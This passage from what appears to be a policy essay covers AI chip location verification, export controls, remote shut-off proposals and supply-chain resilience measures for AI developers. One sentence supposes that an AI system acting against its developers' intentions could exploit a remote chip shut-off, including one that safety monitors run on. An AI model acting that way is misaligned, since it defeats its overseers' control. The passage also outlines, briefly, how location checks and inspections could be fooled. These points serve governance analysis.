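*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this approach on a rented machine. One of the 169 computers that responded had a false registered location, which made its reply seem impossibly fast. The method discarded that reading because it conflicted with the others.

Avellar and Grunewald rate such checks as highly effective and unintrusive, although nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. A chip has to be running to reply, so the checks can't track one in a warehouse or on a ship. In March 2026, a US House committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

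Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers could send the replies through other computers. But that would make a chip look farther away, so it would not help a smuggler in Shenzhen pretend that the chip is in Singapore. Stealing the chip's secret key would help, because a computer in Singapore could then reply in the chip's place. Researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors in 2025, which shows that such theft is possible with some hardware.

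Hoefer's other objection, that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it, is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or a Chinese one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise treats location as a first step, after which governments would still have to verify what the chips are doing.

A location check alone also doesn't stop anyone from using a chip in the wrong place. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes hardware that could act against such chips directly. But Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' intentions, might exploit a remote shut-off. If most AI chips had the same shut-off, it would be a single point of failure for the whole industry, including any safety monitors that run on those chips.

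### The power that comes with oversight

A government that can withhold chips to stop a dangerous training run can also use that power to weaken a rival or help a favoured company. Sastry and colleagues count this concentration of power among the main risks of their proposals. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the properties that make chips easy to govern also make it easy for companies and states to exclude others, so shared public computing becomes the exception.

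The November rule gives some support to this worry. The US export agency had advised that its rules did not cover renting computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that the agency now appears to claim authority over such renting, after supporting a bill that would have granted it that authority. The rule also requires foundries and packaging companies to obtain a licence before they transfer certain advanced chips, unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Designers headquartered in Israel, among other countries, can't qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

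Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting these powers by exempting small-scale computing, reviewing thresholds at least yearly and allowing appeals to the courts. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve the largest training runs, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. This would stop any one party from acting alone, but it would give each a veto.

Concentration may still be useful for oversight despite this objection, but the case for preserving it on purpose is weaker because the benefit depends on how well courts and legislatures restrain whoever controls the supply.

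### Comparing five measures

Developers can't do much to change the structure of the chip industry, but they can choose how to protect themselves. The table compares how five measures affect each kind of failure.

| Measure | Interruption | Corruption | Leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Helps if the two are independent | Helps if someone compares their work | Can make it worse | Spare capacity and adapting software |
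| Stockpile | Helps until it runs out | Helps if the stock is older than the fault | No effect | Storage and loss of value |
| Separation of duties | Can make it worse | Helps | Helps | Slower work and more coordination |
| Rehearsed switching | Helps | Speeds up recovery | Little effect | Engineers' time |
| Direct supervision | Helps somewhat | Helps | Helps | Inspections and legal work |

The evidence that a second supplier reduces risk comes mostly from gradual changes. Samsung replaced SK Hynix over several months, and Google could plan its departure from Scale AI. Neither case shows how well a second supplier copes when the first suddenly stops.

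Stockpiles have worked for cheap materials. Large chipmakers got through the neon shortage of 2022 partly on their reserves, while carmakers with little stock came close to halting production when Nexperia's chips stopped arriving. AI chips are less suited to stockpiling because they lose value quickly. If the price of a given amount of computing fell by 30 per cent a year, $100 million worth of idle chips would lose about $16 million in six months. Barnett also warns that governments might stockpile chips before a ban on advanced AI, which would make the ban harder to enforce.

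Separation of duties means that no supplier holds everything needed to do harm. For example, a developer could encrypt its weights and split the key among three companies. If using the key takes all three parts, the chance of a leak falls to 0.000008, but the chance that the developer can't use the key rises to 0.059, because any one company can block it. If any two parts are enough, both chances are about 0.0012. The evidence for this measure is thin. The group that reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview needed information from one supplier and a login from another, and it obtained both.

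A rehearsal shows whether a backup will work when the developer needs it. If the main supplier and the backup each have a 0.02 chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 0.0004. If the switch to the backup works only half the time, the chance of losing service is 0.0102, about 25 times as high. If rehearsals raise the switch's success rate to 95 per cent, the chance falls to 0.0014. These success rates are invented, but the AWS outage of October 2025 suggests that the problem is real. After restoring the database entry, engineers took another three hours to clear a backlog of server leases, for which they had no established procedure.

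Direct supervision has the best experimental support. In the Gujarat trial, independently paid auditors and surprise rechecks sharply reduced false reports of compliance, though inspecting a data centre would cost far more than those factory audits did. Avellar and Grunewald recommend on-site visits mainly for high-risk exports, with cheaper remote checks for the rest. They also suggest letting accredited private auditors do some of the work, because the US export agency has a small budget.

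Inspectors can still be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald write that the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers, while one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against this by asking for the company representatives' credentials beforehand, checking them on arrival, and testing whether the machines run. Employees may also know what an inspector misses. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. An AI developer could similarly reward its suppliers' staff for reporting poisoned data or stolen weights.
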